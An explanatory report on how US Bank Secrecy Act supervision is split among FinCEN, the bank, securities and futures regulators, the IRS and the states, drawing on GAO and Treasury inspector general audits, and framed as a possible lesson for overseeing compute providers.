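# Divided anti-money-laundering supervision in the United States and its lessons for compute oversight

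## What does the Bank Secrecy Act require, and why do other agencies check compliance for FinCEN?

The Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) is the main United States law against money laundering, which means passing criminal proceeds through ordinary-looking transactions to hide their source. Congress passed it in 1970 and has amended it many times since. It requires banks, brokers, casinos, money transmitters and other financial firms to keep records, report certain transactions to the government and run internal compliance programs. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury Department bureau with fewer than 300 staff, writes the rules and holds the reports. It leaves routine inspections to the federal bank regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the states.

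The Bank Secrecy Act limits bank secrecy, despite its name. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act History and Law* (2025), a chapter of its examiners' manual, Congress passed the law after reports of people carrying bags of cash of doubtful origin into banks. Congress was also worried that Americans were using other countries' secrecy laws to hide illegal activity. Bankers challenged the reporting rules as an unconstitutional search, but the Supreme Court rejected the challenge in 1974.

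Writers on AI policy study this regime because some of them want companies that rent out computing power to identify and report on their customers, much as banks do. Some agency would then have to check that the companies complied.

### What a covered firm must do

The oldest duty is to keep records, generally for five years. Under the thresholds in force in August 2025, a firm must record any loan of more than $10,000 and any transfer of more than $10,000 out of the country. A nonbank firm that wires $3,000 or more for a customer must record the sender, date, amount and receiving institution. Firms must also record sales of money orders and cashier's checks bought with $3,000 to $10,000 in cash.

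A firm must also file a currency transaction report with FinCEN whenever one person moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Smaller amounts are added together, so a customer who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon triggers a report. Splitting up a transaction to stay under the threshold, known as structuring, has been a crime since 1986. Banks may skip the report for some customers, such as government bodies and companies listed on a stock exchange, but nonbank firms generally may not.

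Unlike the currency report, which depends on the amount of cash, a suspicious activity report (SAR) requires judgment. A bank must file one on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it suspects that the money comes from crime, that the customer designed the transaction to evade the BSA, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and is out of character for that customer. The threshold is $2,000 for most money services businesses, the nonbank firms that transmit, exchange or cash money. SARs are confidential, and the firm may not tell the customer that it has filed one. The SAR requirement is also harder to check, because an examiner can find missing currency reports by comparing the cash ledger with the filings but has to judge what the firm should have noticed to find a missing SAR.

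The fourth duty is customer identification, the core of what the industry calls know-your-customer (KYC) rules. A bank opening an account must collect the customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, and must verify the customer's identity as far as reasonable and practicable. It must also check the customer against any government lists of known or suspected terrorists. Its written procedures must cover what to do when it cannot establish who the customer is, including when to refuse or close the account and when to file a SAR. Brokers, mutual funds and futures firms have parallel rules. Money transmitters often don't open accounts, so they must identify customers mainly for single transactions above a set size.

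Finally, the firm needs an anti-money-laundering program with four elements:

- written policies, procedures and controls
- a designated compliance officer
- continuing training for employees
- independent testing of whether the program works

FinCEN's 2006 guidance for money services businesses allows a business's own employee to do the independent review, as long as the employee is not the compliance officer and does not report to that officer.

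The statute defines "financial institution" broadly enough to include vehicle dealers, but in 2002 FinCEN suspended the program requirement for every industry that did not yet have its own rule. In practice, the list that applies is the one in the regulations, which still includes some unlikely businesses. *General Provisions*, in the government's online edition of the rules (the eCFR), defines a check casher as anyone who cashes more than $1,000 in checks for one person in one day, with a few exceptions. A grocery store that raises its check-cashing limit can therefore become a money services business, which must register with the Treasury within 180 days.

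### Rule-writing, examination, enforcement and prosecution

Getting firms to meet these duties involves four jobs, which American law hands to different agencies in different combinations.

The BSA gives the Treasury Secretary broad discretion to decide by rule which businesses are covered and what they must do, and FinCEN now exercises that discretion. In 2013, for example, FinCEN issued guidance explaining that businesses that exchange virtual currency are generally money transmitters under the existing rules, so they had the duties of money transmitters without new legislation.

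In an examination, an examiner reads the firm's written program, samples its transactions, compares them with what the firm filed and writes up what is missing. Enforcement is the formal action that may follow, such as an order to fix the program or a civil fine. For instance, a money services business that fails to register faces a civil penalty of $5,000 for each violation, and each day the violation continues counts as a new one. The Treasury has six years from the transaction to assess a penalty for most BSA violations.

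The Justice Department brings criminal charges, and it can do so even after a firm has paid a civil penalty for the same conduct. Criminal cases do not always begin with an examiner. Justice officials said that most criminal cases against financial institutions start as investigations of individuals, such as drug traffickers, according to *Bank Secrecy Act* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress.

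If an IRS examiner finds that a money transmitter has filed no currency reports for a year, the IRS can send the firm a letter listing the violations and suggesting corrections, but it cannot fine the firm. For a fine, it must refer the case to FinCEN, whose staff decide whether a penalty is warranted. If the examiner suspects a deliberate crime, the case may go to the IRS's criminal investigators, and the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges. If the firm were a national bank, the regulator that found the problem could fine the bank and order it to fix the problem, without waiting for FinCEN.

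### How the division arose

Other agencies were checking compliance with the BSA before FinCEN existed. Congress gave the BSA's powers to the Treasury Secretary and allowed the Secretary to delegate them. By October 1985, the Treasury had delegated compliance checks to seven federal financial regulators. GAO reported in June 1986 that the IRS and the Customs Service also did part of this work, and that an assistant secretary at the Treasury coordinated all of the agencies.

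In testimony summarized in *Federal Regulatory Agencies' Efforts To Ensure Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1985), GAO told Congress that the regulators generally put their own missions ahead of the BSA because they believed their resources were limited. They also lacked detailed procedures for BSA examinations and applied the procedures they had inconsistently. The main weakness of relying on other agencies' examiners was therefore documented before most of the present system existed.

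Until 1986, the BSA penalized people for failing to file a report or lying on one, but not for laundering itself. That year, the Money Laundering Control Act made laundering a crime. It also directed each federal bank regulator to require the institutions it supervised to set up and maintain procedures for complying with the BSA. This gave the bank regulators a statutory BSA duty in addition to the one Treasury had delegated to them, but Congress never gave the IRS an equivalent.

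The IRS examines the financial institutions that are not assigned to another agency. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Directive 15-41* (1992), which replaced a 1987 version, made the IRS responsible for all financial institutions "not currently examined by Federal bank supervisory agencies for safety and soundness", except securities firms and the Postal Service. A safety and soundness examination checks whether a bank is well run and solvent. The Treasury has since cancelled the directive, but a regulation now gives the IRS much the same assignment. Whenever the Treasury extends BSA duties to an industry with no federal financial regulator, the IRS therefore becomes its examiner by default, even if no one has considered whether a tax agency is suited to the job.

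FinCEN began as an intelligence office and took on the supervision of firms later. The Treasury founded it on April 25, 1990, through *Treasury Order 105-08*, which directed it to pool expertise on money laundering from across the government and private industry, and to run a data service through which other agencies could use BSA reports. A 1992 law, the Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act, let the Treasury require firms to report suspicious transactions and maintain compliance programs. In May 1994 the Treasury delegated overall authority for the BSA to FinCEN's director.

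When FinCEN took charge, the examiners already had their assignments. The bank regulators worked under their own statutes, and the IRS held its share under a separate Treasury directive. *Treasury Order 180-01*, which later replaced both the founding order and the 1994 delegation, expressly left the IRS and Customs directives in place. Official documents now describe FinCEN as having delegated examination to the other agencies. This is legally correct, but it can give the impression that FinCEN once did the examining itself and chose to give it up.

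The largest expansion followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. The USA PATRIOT Act, signed that October, made FinCEN a full bureau of the Treasury and required every institution on the statutory list to have an anti-money-laundering program unless FinCEN exempted it. This requirement applied for the first time to mutual funds, securities brokers, money services businesses, some futures firms and insurance companies. The SEC and the CFTC could examine the securities and futures firms, but money services businesses and insurers had no federal financial regulator, so the IRS examined them.

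### The case for using other agencies' examiners

The practical argument for delegation is that other agencies were already examining many of these firms. A bank regulator sends examiners to review a bank's loans and capital, and they check BSA compliance during the same examination. Those examiners know the bank's business and have a continuing relationship with its management. If FinCEN did this work itself, it would need its own examiners, and a second set of examiners would visit the bank.

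Numbers add to the argument. The GAO's 2009 audit contains a count of the firms under BSA supervision, most of it as of September 2008:

| Type of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| Banks, thrifts and credit unions | 16,664 |
| Securities broker-dealers | about 5,550 |
| Mutual funds | 683 |
| Futures firms (commission merchants and introducing brokers) | 1,799 |
| Money services businesses that the IRS had identified | more than 200,000 |

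FinCEN had the equivalent of 259 full-time employees in fiscal 2025, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for fiscal year 2027. For fiscal 2026 it has an appropriation of $185.2 million and a planned staff of 273. Actual headcount may be lower. AML Intelligence's *Number of FinCEN staff cut by 11% over last year* (2026) cites New York Times figures of 244 people in November 2025, down from 275 a year earlier. The administration has requested $210.2 million and 314 full-time equivalents for fiscal 2027.

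Dividing the old count of firms by the planned staff of 273 gives more than 800 firms per employee, or about 90 without the money services businesses. The comparison is rough because the two figures are more than fifteen years apart, and GAO noted in 2009 that financial firms were already becoming fewer and larger. But the true ratio would have to be many times lower for FinCEN to examine every firm itself, especially since most of its staff time goes to other work. FinCEN is also the country's financial intelligence unit, which analyzes BSA reports and passes the results to law enforcement. It received nearly 29 million filings in fiscal 2025, or roughly 110,000 per employee.

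FinCEN is therefore far too small to do the examinations itself, and for banks, the argument for adding BSA checks to existing examinations seems sound. The argument is much weaker for the bottom row of the table, which holds close to nine-tenths of the firms. No federal examiner was already visiting check cashers and money transmitters to check their solvency, so the IRS had no existing visit to add a BSA check to. The IRS also cannot readily use its tax audits for this purpose, because a federal court held in 1983 that its examiners may not gather tax information under the pretense of a BSA examination. The manual still includes this rule.

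## Who may examine a firm, and who may punish it?

Section 1010.810 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations assigns most of the authority to examine and punish firms. It allows nine agencies to examine firms for BSA compliance, but only FinCEN may impose the BSA's civil penalties, with a narrow exception for the IRS. Unlike the IRS, the bank regulators, the SEC, the CFTC and the states can also examine firms under their own laws, and can punish them under those laws without FinCEN.

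### The regulation, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph (a), as it stood in the eCFR in June 2026, gives FinCEN's Director overall authority for enforcement and compliance. This includes the "coordination and direction" of every agency that exercises delegated authority, meaning power to examine for BSA compliance that the Treasury or FinCEN has given it. FinCEN therefore has formal authority to tell these agencies how to run their BSA examinations.

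Paragraph (b) names the examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that charters national banks, examines every institution "regularly examined for safety and soundness by national bank examiners". The same rule applies to the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), each for the institutions it regularly examines. A bank's BSA examiner is therefore whichever federal agency already examines it, and changes if the bank changes regulator. The list still includes the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which Congress abolished in 1989, but this does no harm today because other agencies on the list now examine the savings institutions it supervised.

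The SEC examines securities brokers, dealers and investment companies such as mutual funds. The CFTC examines futures firms, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) examines government-sponsored housing lenders such as Fannie Mae. Customs and Border Protection checks the reports that people must file when they move more than $10,000 in cash across the border.

Paragraph (b)(8) leaves the remaining firms to the IRS, much as the old Treasury directive did. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a proposed rule, lists eleven classes of firm that must run compliance programs. By default the IRS examines six of them: casinos, money services businesses, insurance companies, dealers in precious metals and jewels, operators of credit card systems, and loan or finance companies. It also examines a few depository institutions, including state-chartered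 credit unions without federal insurance, according to *Introduction and Program Structure* (2025), another chapter of the IRS examiners' manual.

The list of examiners may change on January 1, 2028. FinCEN published a rule in September 2024 that would extend BSA duties to investment advisers and amend the section containing the list, but it has delayed the change until that date, according to GovInfo's copy of the 2026 proposal and a note in *Enforcement*, CustomsMobile's online copy of the regulation.

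Under paragraph (c), Customs investigates crimes involving the border reports and the IRS investigates all other criminal violations of the BSA rules.

Paragraph (d) leaves civil penalties to FinCEN's Director, so IRS examiners have to refer their cases. The maximum penalties rise with inflation. Since January 17, 2025, a single negligent violation has carried a fine of up to $1,430, and a pattern of negligence up to $111,308. The maximum for a willful violation ranges from $71,545 to $286,184. The statute's $5,000 penalty for failing to register as a money transmitting business has risen to $10,556.

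Paragraph (e) requires the examining agencies to send FinCEN periodic reports, in whatever form and at whatever intervals FinCEN chooses. An agency "may" also send FinCEN evidence of a specific violation at any time, but the paragraph does not require it to. FinCEN has had to obtain that information through separate agreements with each agency.

Paragraph (f) lets both FinCEN and the agencies with delegated authority examine a financial institution's records for BSA purposes. FinCEN therefore kept the right to examine firms itself, but it lacks the staff to do so routinely.

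Paragraph (g) contains the IRS's exception. People in the United States who hold foreign financial accounts must report them, and in April 2003 FinCEN delegated enforcement of that duty to the IRS through a memorandum of agreement. The IRS can impose and collect penalties, issue rulings and seek injunctions concerning these reports. The exception is of little use against a money transmitter that has ignored suspicious customers, because it covers foreign accounts and not the transmitter's compliance program.

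A later part of the same regulations lets senior IRS officials issue a summons in a civil BSA investigation, which compels a firm's officers to testify under oath and hand over its books. So the IRS can force a money transmitter to produce the evidence of a violation, but must still ask FinCEN to impose the fine.

### Authority that does not come from FinCEN

Independent authority is power to examine or punish that an agency holds under its own statute, whatever FinCEN decides. The bank regulators have the strongest version, which rests on the duty that Congress gave them in 1986. It stands in section 1818(s) of title 12 of the United States Code, which the Federal Reserve reprints in its regulatory service, and it works in steps:

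1. Each federal bank regulator must issue rules requiring its banks to maintain procedures for complying with the BSA.
2. Every examination of a bank must include a review of those procedures, and the examination report must describe any problem with them.
3. If the bank has no adequate procedures, or has failed to correct a problem that the regulator reported earlier, the regulator must issue a cease-and-desist order, which is a binding order to stop the violation.

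Section 1786(q) imposes the same duties on the NCUA for credit unions. Bank regulators can also fine a bank under title 12 for breaking any applicable law, including the BSA. They cannot impose the BSA's own penalties, but the difference may not matter much to a bank, which loses money either way. FinCEN can also fine the bank separately for the same failure.

Regulators have issued orders sparingly, even though the third step says "must". In fiscal 2008 the federal bank regulators completed 9,442 BSA examinations and cited 6,385 violations, according to GAO. They took 3,416 informal actions and only 37 formal ones. Regulators told GAO that informal action is generally enough for a technical lapse, or for a failure in one part of a program that does not amount to failure of the whole program. The regulator judges whether a bank has a faulty procedure or no adequate procedures.

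Banking law also lets the FDIC step in when another federal bank regulator does too little. The FDIC may recommend in writing that the regulator take action against an insured bank. If the regulator neither acts nor offers an acceptable plan within 60 days, the FDIC's board can vote to act itself, but only on grounds such as unsafe practices or a risk to depositors. The FDIC also controls the heaviest penalty short of closing a bank, which is ending its deposit insurance. It must begin proceedings to end the insurance when a court convicts a state-chartered bank of money laundering, and it may begin them after a conviction for certain BSA crimes.

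Securities and futures regulators also enforce BSA requirements, but they do so through their own rules. Congress created the SEC and the CFTC to protect investors and keep markets fair, not to fight money laundering. But both can inspect the books of the firms they regulate and have issued rules requiring those firms to comply with the BSA. A broker that breaks a BSA reporting rule therefore also breaks an SEC rule, which the SEC can enforce.

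Self-regulatory organizations do most of the examining in these industries. They are private bodies that write and enforce rules for their members under federal oversight. The main ones are the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) for brokers and the National Futures Association (NFA) for futures firms. In fiscal 2008, self-regulators carried out 2,259 of the 2,595 BSA examinations of broker-dealers and took 23 of the 25 formal enforcement actions. They can fine, suspend or expel a member. Mutual funds do not belong to a self-regulator, so the SEC examines them itself. The CFTC told GAO that it does not routinely examine firms and instead checks the work of the futures self-regulators.

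States have their own powers over the banks they charter, and many also license money transmitters. They can act against both under state law, but some states do so more actively than others.

The IRS has no independent authority of this kind. The closest it comes is administering a parallel rule in the tax code, which requires car dealers, boat sellers and other businesses to report cash payments of more than $10,000. Even for those businesses, it needed a 2015 agreement with FinCEN before it could also examine them under the BSA.

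If FinCEN withdrew all its delegations, IRS examiners would have to stop reviewing firms' BSA procedures. The OCC, which has its own authority, would still have to review those procedures at every national bank, and could still order changes and impose fines. FinCEN also has less control over agencies that have their own authority. Its 2026 proposal would require bank regulators to consult it before significant supervisory actions, but only when they act under authority that FinCEN delegated.

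### The supervisors side by side

"Delegation" in this table means authority under section 1010.810. FinCEN can impose BSA penalties on firms in every row, and the Justice Department can prosecute them.

| Supervisor | Firms covered | Source of authority | Power to examine | Power to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN | All firms with BSA duties | BSA, through the Treasury Secretary | Yes, but leaves routine work to others | BSA civil penalties |
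| OCC | National banks and federal savings institutions | Delegation and banking law | Yes | Orders and fines under banking law |
| Federal Reserve | State-chartered banks that are Federal Reserve members | Delegation and banking law | Yes, often with the state | Orders and fines under banking law |
| FDIC | Other state-chartered banks with federal deposit insurance | Delegation and banking law | Yes, often with the state | Orders, fines and loss of insurance |
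| NCUA | Federally insured credit unions | Delegation and credit-union law | Yes; states lead at state-chartered ones | Orders and fines under credit-union law |
| SEC | Broker-dealers and mutual funds | Delegation and securities law | Yes | Action for breaking SEC rules |
| FINRA and other securities self-regulators | Member broker-dealers | Securities law and their own rules | Yes; they do most of it | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
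| CFTC | Futures firms | Delegation and commodities law | Yes, but mainly oversees self-regulators | Action for breaking CFTC rules |
| NFA and the futures exchanges | Member futures firms | Commodities law and their own rules | Yes | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
| FHFA | Government-sponsored housing lenders | Delegation and housing-finance law | Yes | Orders and fines under housing-finance law |
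| IRS | Money services businesses, casinos, insurers, jewel dealers and other firms with no federal financial regulator | Delegation only | Yes | Penalties for foreign-account reports only; otherwise letters and referrals |
| Customs and Border Protection | People who move cash across the border | Delegation and customs law | Yes | Seizure of unreported cash |
| State agencies | State-chartered banks and credit unions; money services businesses that need a state license | State law | Varies by state | Action under state law |

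The IRS had the least power to punish financial firms but was responsible for by far the most of them in the 2008 count. Its figure of more than 200,000 money services businesses overstates the number of companies because, according to GAO, the database counted each location separately, so a chain of check-cashing shops could appear many times. But the figure left out jewel dealers and several other industries, whose numbers the IRS had not yet established.

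### One customer and four firms

Suppose a holding company owns four firms: a national bank, a state-chartered bank that is not a Federal Reserve member, a broker-dealer, and a money transmitter licensed in several states. A man who says he runs a car wash is a customer of all four.

On each of ten consecutive business days, he takes $8,000 in cash to the money transmitter and sends it to his account at the national bank. No single day's cash exceeds $10,000, so the transmitter files no currency reports. But ten near-identical payments just below the limit are a common sign of structuring, and the transmitter should probably file a SAR. An IRS examiner who samples the right weeks can see the cash payments in the transmitter's records, then search its filed reports and find that the SAR is missing. A state licensing examiner can read the same records. Neither examiner routinely sees what happens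 to the money after it leaves the transmitter.

The national bank receives ten electronic transfers of $8,000. Its OCC examiner sees no cash, and the amounts look plausible for a car wash. A sharp examiner might wonder why a man with a bank account pays another company to carry cash to it. But the examiner would need the transmitter's records to find out how he brought in the money.

The customer then moves all $80,000 to the state-chartered bank and leaves it there for a week. The FDIC, the state banking department, or both examine that bank. Their examiners see one transfer in from another bank, in the customer's own name, and one transfer out a week later. This is the least suspicious part of the chain, and an examiner could reasonably pass over it.

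Finally, the money goes to the broker-dealer. The customer buys shares in a bond fund, sells them three days later and asks the broker to send the proceeds to a company abroad. A FINRA examiner would recognize the quick sale and foreign transfer as a warning sign and ask whether the broker had investigated. But the broker's records show only that the money came from a bank account in the customer's name, not the ten cash payments.

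FinCEN can connect the four firms only through the reports they file. If the transmitter and the broker both filed SARs naming the customer, an analyst could link the two reports. If neither did, FinCEN would have no report of these transactions, because the firms keep the records of ordinary transfers themselves.

GAO found that no single regulator examined BSA procedures for all of a large institution's functions, even though the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies. The holding company itself is better placed to look at the whole group. Industry representatives told GAO that large groups run a single compliance program across their businesses, so the group's compliance staff could follow the $80,000 from the counter to the foreign transfer if the group's computer systems were connected.

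This arrangement both duplicates work and leaves a gap. All four firms may use the same written policy, and each supervisor reads it. Industry officials described a case in which one regulator approved a common procedure and another asked for different wording. Yet none of those supervisors would ordinarily follow one customer's money through all four firms.

That gap is easy to exaggerate, because examiners test whether a firm's controls work by sampling transactions, and tracing a particular launderer is mainly a job for criminal investigators. An IRS examiner who found the missing SAR would have done the job properly without knowing about the bond fund. It is harder to judge the group's program as a whole, because a weakness in how the four firms share warnings might not appear in an examination of any one of them.

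Much of this depends on the group's legal structure. If the money transmitter were a department of the national bank rather than a separate company, the OCC would examine the cash counter and the bank account together, even though the customer's behavior and the risk would be the same.

If each firm had seriously neglected its controls, the punishments would differ too. The OCC could order the national bank to repair its program and fine it. The FDIC and the state could do the same to the state-chartered bank, and FINRA or the SEC could discipline the broker. The IRS could send the transmitter a letter and refer the case to FinCEN. Until FinCEN acted, only the states that had licensed the transmitter could impose a civil penalty for its compliance failures.

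### Divided and overlapping jurisdiction

Describing the BSA system as "fragmented" blurs divided and overlapping jurisdiction, which fail in different ways. When jurisdiction is divided, each firm has one supervisor and different firms have different ones, so a supervisor can miss activity that crosses from one firm to another, as in the example. When jurisdiction overlaps, several supervisors may examine or punish the same firm. The firm may then face the same questions twice, or each supervisor may assume that another has already asked them.

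The United States gives some supervisory powers to a single agency and lets several agencies share others, sometimes for the same firm. Only the OCC routinely examines a national bank for BSA compliance, since it does not share that jurisdiction with the states, but the OCC and FinCEN can each fine the bank for the same failure. The IRS and every state that licenses a money transmitter may examine it, but FinCEN is the only federal agency that can impose a civil fine under the BSA for a failure in the transmitter's anti-money-laundering program.

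Some supervisors have found ways to reduce the duplication. When a futures firm belongs to several exchanges, a joint committee of the self-regulators appoints one of them to examine it and the others receive the results. This in effect divides their overlapping jurisdiction firm by firm. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC can take turns with state examiners at the banks they share. Futures self-regulators told GAO that they might shorten their examination of a futures firm that is also a broker if FINRA had examined the firm within the past six months and found nothing serious, and if the firm used the same compliance officer and procedures for both businesses.

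These arrangements work only if supervisors use them. One industry representative told GAO that FINRA and the futures self-regulators coordinated well and shared their work. Another reported never having seen them coordinate on a BSA examination.

Overlap also lets one agency act when another does not, a benefit that complaints about duplication tend to leave out. FinCEN can fine a bank that its regulator has treated leniently, and the FDIC has its 60-day procedure. This backup is weaker for money transmitters. A state can step in if the transmitter needs a license there, but the IRS cannot impose a fine itself if FinCEN declines to act on its referral.

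### What GAO's 2009 audit asked and concluded

GAO's 2009 audit remains useful because it examined the whole arrangement rather than a single agency. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations requested it after members of Congress questioned how well so many supervisors were coordinating. GAO set out to describe how the law divided the work and to assess both FinCEN's performance and how the other agencies were doing their share and coordinating with each other. The audit ran from October 2007 to February 2009.

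GAO's auditors read the laws, the agencies' guidance and their agreements with each other. They interviewed officials at FinCEN, the Justice Department, the IRS and all the federal financial regulators, along with selected state banking agencies, self-regulators and trade associations. They also spoke to 20 depository institutions, 8 securities firms and 2 futures firms. The depository institutions included the 5 that filed the most SARs, and GAO picked the other 15 at random, taking into account how many SARs they had filed.

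GAO's verdict was mildly favorable. It found that the agencies had improved their BSA work, and it gave particular credit to the bank regulators, who had published a common examination manual with FinCEN in 2005. Most of the industry officials it interviewed thought the manual had made examinations clearer and more consistent. The faults that GAO found lay mainly between agencies:

- The IRS and the states did not fully coordinate their examination schedules.
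- FinCEN and the IRS had no agreed process for communicating about referrals.
- Some supervisors had no direct electronic access to BSA reports.
- The regulators had no regular meeting at which all of them could discuss examinations without the industry in the room.

The existing advisory group brought the agencies together twice a year, but industry representatives also attended, so examiners could not discuss confidential procedures or findings there.

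GAO made four recommendations, one for each of these faults, and the agencies broadly accepted them. None would have transferred power between agencies. GAO noted that the IRS's limited enforcement authority could delay feedback to firms and leave known deficiencies uncorrected, but it recommended better communication with FinCEN rather than giving the IRS power to fine.

The choice of interviews also affects how widely the favorable verdict applies. All 30 firms came from industries whose regulators can both examine and punish them. GAO heard from money services businesses through their trade associations, so its direct evidence from firms was weakest for the industry where the two powers were most divided.

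## What happens to firms that no bank or securities regulator supervises?

The IRS is responsible for examining most of these firms, but it rarely does so and usually can do no more than write a letter about what it finds. In 2005 it examined about one in 29 of the firms it knew of. In a random sample of its examinations from 2014 to 2016, three-quarters found violations, and examiners referred none of those cases to FinCEN for a penalty. Other firms had no compliance program to examine because FinCEN did not write a rule requiring one until 2020 or later.

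### Why the IRS kept the job

When Congress widened the BSA in 2001, it also told the Treasury to report on whether the IRS should keep examining money services businesses and casinos. The U.S. Treasury's *Report to Congress in Accordance with §357 of the USA PATRIOT Act* (2002) recommended no change.

The Treasury argued for using the IRS because of its capacity. The IRS had offices across the country and employees who could read accounts. It already dealt with more than 100 million taxpayers, so 160,600 money services businesses and casinos would be a small addition. FinCEN had fewer than 30 people in regulatory work and no regional offices. The Treasury saw no other agency with similar skills and resources.

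That explains why FinCEN did not take over, but it reveals little about how well the IRS was doing the job. The Treasury acknowledged that the IRS had judged its BSA program mainly by the hours employees spent on it. It promised better measures but did not propose letting the IRS impose fines.

The referral system did produce penalties at the time. Of the 16 cases in which FinCEN had fined firms or individuals over the previous three years, 14 came from IRS referrals: eight against casinos, four against check cashers or the people who ran them, and two against currency exchangers. IRS examiners were finding few problems, with deficiencies reported in 633 of roughly 4,400 examinations (14 percent) in fiscal 2001.

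### Finding the firms

A bank needs a charter to open, so its regulator always has a list of the banks it supervises. No federal agency charters a liquor store that cashes checks, so the IRS has to find such businesses itself. According to a December 2006 GAO audit of FinCEN and the IRS, staff searched BSA reports, commercial databases, websites and the yellow pages, then wrote to businesses that seemed to be covered. Some did not reply, and IRS officials said they often had to visit a business to determine whether the BSA applied.

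The rules make these businesses harder to find, because nobody can tell by looking at a store whether it stays under the $1,000 check-cashing limit. A store that only acts as an agent for a money-transfer company does not have to register with FinCEN. IRS officials wanted agents to register too, but FinCEN gave priority to cleaning up its existing list. Tax returns might reveal more of these businesses, but tax-secrecy law keeps BSA examiners from using them for this purpose.

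In 2006 the IRS's database held 107,246 firms that might be covered by anti-money-laundering rules. A 1997 study for FinCEN had estimated that there were 158,000 money services businesses, and another in 2005 estimated 203,207. The later figure is less precise than it looks, because only about 10 percent of the 24,000 businesses surveyed responded. But officials at FinCEN, the IRS and the Treasury agreed that the IRS had found only some of the firms it was supposed to examine.

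### How often a firm can expect a visit

Dividing the number of firms by the number of examinations in a year gives the average wait for a visit. The best match between the two figures is for 2005:

| Fiscal year | BSA examinations | Firms | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | about 4,400 | 160,600 (estimate) | 36 years |
| 2005 | 3,712 | 107,246 (IRS database) | 29 years |
| 2016 | 7,080 | more than 200,000 (2008 count) | at least 28 years |

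If there really were 200,000 firms in 2005, the wait for an examination was about 54 years. The last row is the least reliable because it combines figures from eight years apart. The 2008 count treated each branch as a separate firm, but this matters little here because examiners mostly visit individual shops.

Visits are spread unevenly across firms, which these averages don't show. In a later audit sample of 105 firms with violations, 43 had already had another BSA review since fiscal 2011. Random visits at any of the rates in the table would have produced fewer than half as many. Examiners evidently return to some firms, so others wait longer than the average or never see an examiner.

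A low visit rate matters less if examiners choose the firms most likely to break the rules, but in 2006 the IRS relied on the judgment and experience of its managers and examiners to choose them. It had a list of risk factors but had never tested whether they predicted violations. It planned a $1.7 million test, in which it would score a random sample of money services businesses for risk and then examine every business in the sample. GAO welcomed the test but noted that the IRS would draw the sample from 59,701 businesses that had filed BSA reports or appeared in someone else's. The sample would therefore exclude any business that ignored the law entirely and that nobody had reported.

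IRS staffing for BSA work rose and then fell. Before October 2004, tax examiners did this work alongside tax audits and collections. The IRS then set up a separate office for it, with more than 300 staff in 33 field offices. The BSA program, including managers and support staff, shrank 23 percent, from the equivalent of 375.5 full-time employees in fiscal 2014 to 288 in fiscal 2016. That was about its size in early 2002, when the IRS had 186 people examining firms under the BSA and another 108 checking cash reports from ordinary businesses. Since 2002, the IRS had also become responsible for insurers and dealers in precious metals.

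### What the inspector general found in 140 cases

The 2014 and 2016 staffing figures come from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. Its report, *Internal Revenue Service's Bank Secrecy Act Program Has Minimal Impact on Compliance* (2018), is the most detailed test of the IRS's role. The auditors randomly sampled 140 of the 24,212 BSA reviews the IRS closed in fiscal years 2014 through 2016. They read the case files, interviewed examiners and tracked referrals through the end of 2017.

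In 105 of the 140 cases, or 75 percent, the examiner had found violations. Allowing for sampling error, the true share among all the cases was probably between 67 and 82 percent. The 105 firms had 383 violations among them:

| Type of violation | Firms | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance program only | 68 | 118 |
| Program and recordkeeping | 32 | 255 |
| Recordkeeping only | 5 | 10 |

All 105 cases ended the same way. The IRS sent the firm Letter 1112, which lists the apparent violations, and closed the case.

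Much of the rise from 14 percent in 2001 to 75 percent probably reflects a change in the law rather than a collapse in compliance. Money services businesses did not have to run compliance programs until after the USA PATRIOT Act, and 100 of the 105 firms with violations had broken the program rules. Recordkeeping violations were found at 37 of the 140 firms, or 26 percent. That is still higher than the 2001 figure, though the IRS may also have become better at spotting problems or at choosing which firms to visit.

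Of the 43 firms that had been through an earlier review, 41 had violations both times, and 26 of those repeated at least one violation. Under IRS guidance, examiners should treat repeated violations and earlier written criticism as evidence of willfulness, which is grounds for referral to FinCEN. TIGTA concluded that the IRS should apparently have referred all 26 firms, but it had referred none.

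The figure of 41 out of 43 does not give the failure rate of the warning letters, because TIGTA looked up the history only of firms that had violations in the later review. A firm that got a letter, fixed its program and passed the next review would be among the 35 clean cases, and TIGTA did not report how many of those had earlier violations. If all 35 did, 76 firms in the sample would have had earlier violations, and 41 of them, or 54 percent, would still have had violations later. That is the assumption most favorable to the letters, so more than half of the warned firms still had violations at the later review.

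Some examiners had reached a similar view on their own. Two told the auditors that the reviews were a "waste of time" when they kept finding the same violations or minor ones they could not refer. Others said they had never referred a case to FinCEN.

### What the reviews cost and what they brought in

TIGTA estimated that the BSA reviews cost $84.1 million in labor over the three years, or about $3,650 each. Over the same period, FinCEN assessed $29.0 million in penalties for willful violations and none for negligent ones. TIGTA noted that the IRS had referred no cases for negligence penalties, so FinCEN had none to consider.

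Comparing fines with labor costs is a crude way to judge an examination program, because the program would succeed without collecting any fines if every firm obeyed the law. The comparison also leaves out the tax that the reviews helped to recover. BSA examiners may not use a review to look into someone's taxes, but they can pass on any signs of tax evasion they find. In the three years, IRS tax auditors closed 2,992 audits that began with leads from the BSA program, which led to $226.4 million in tax assessments. By the end of 2017, taxpayers had paid $77 million of these assessments in full. Some of the assessments may have come from unrelated audits of the same taxpayers, but the sums are still large compared with the penalties.

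The program may therefore have come close to paying for itself through the tax leads it produced. But many of those leads concerned a firm's customers rather than the firm, and collecting tax from customers does not make a check casher train its staff or keep proper records.

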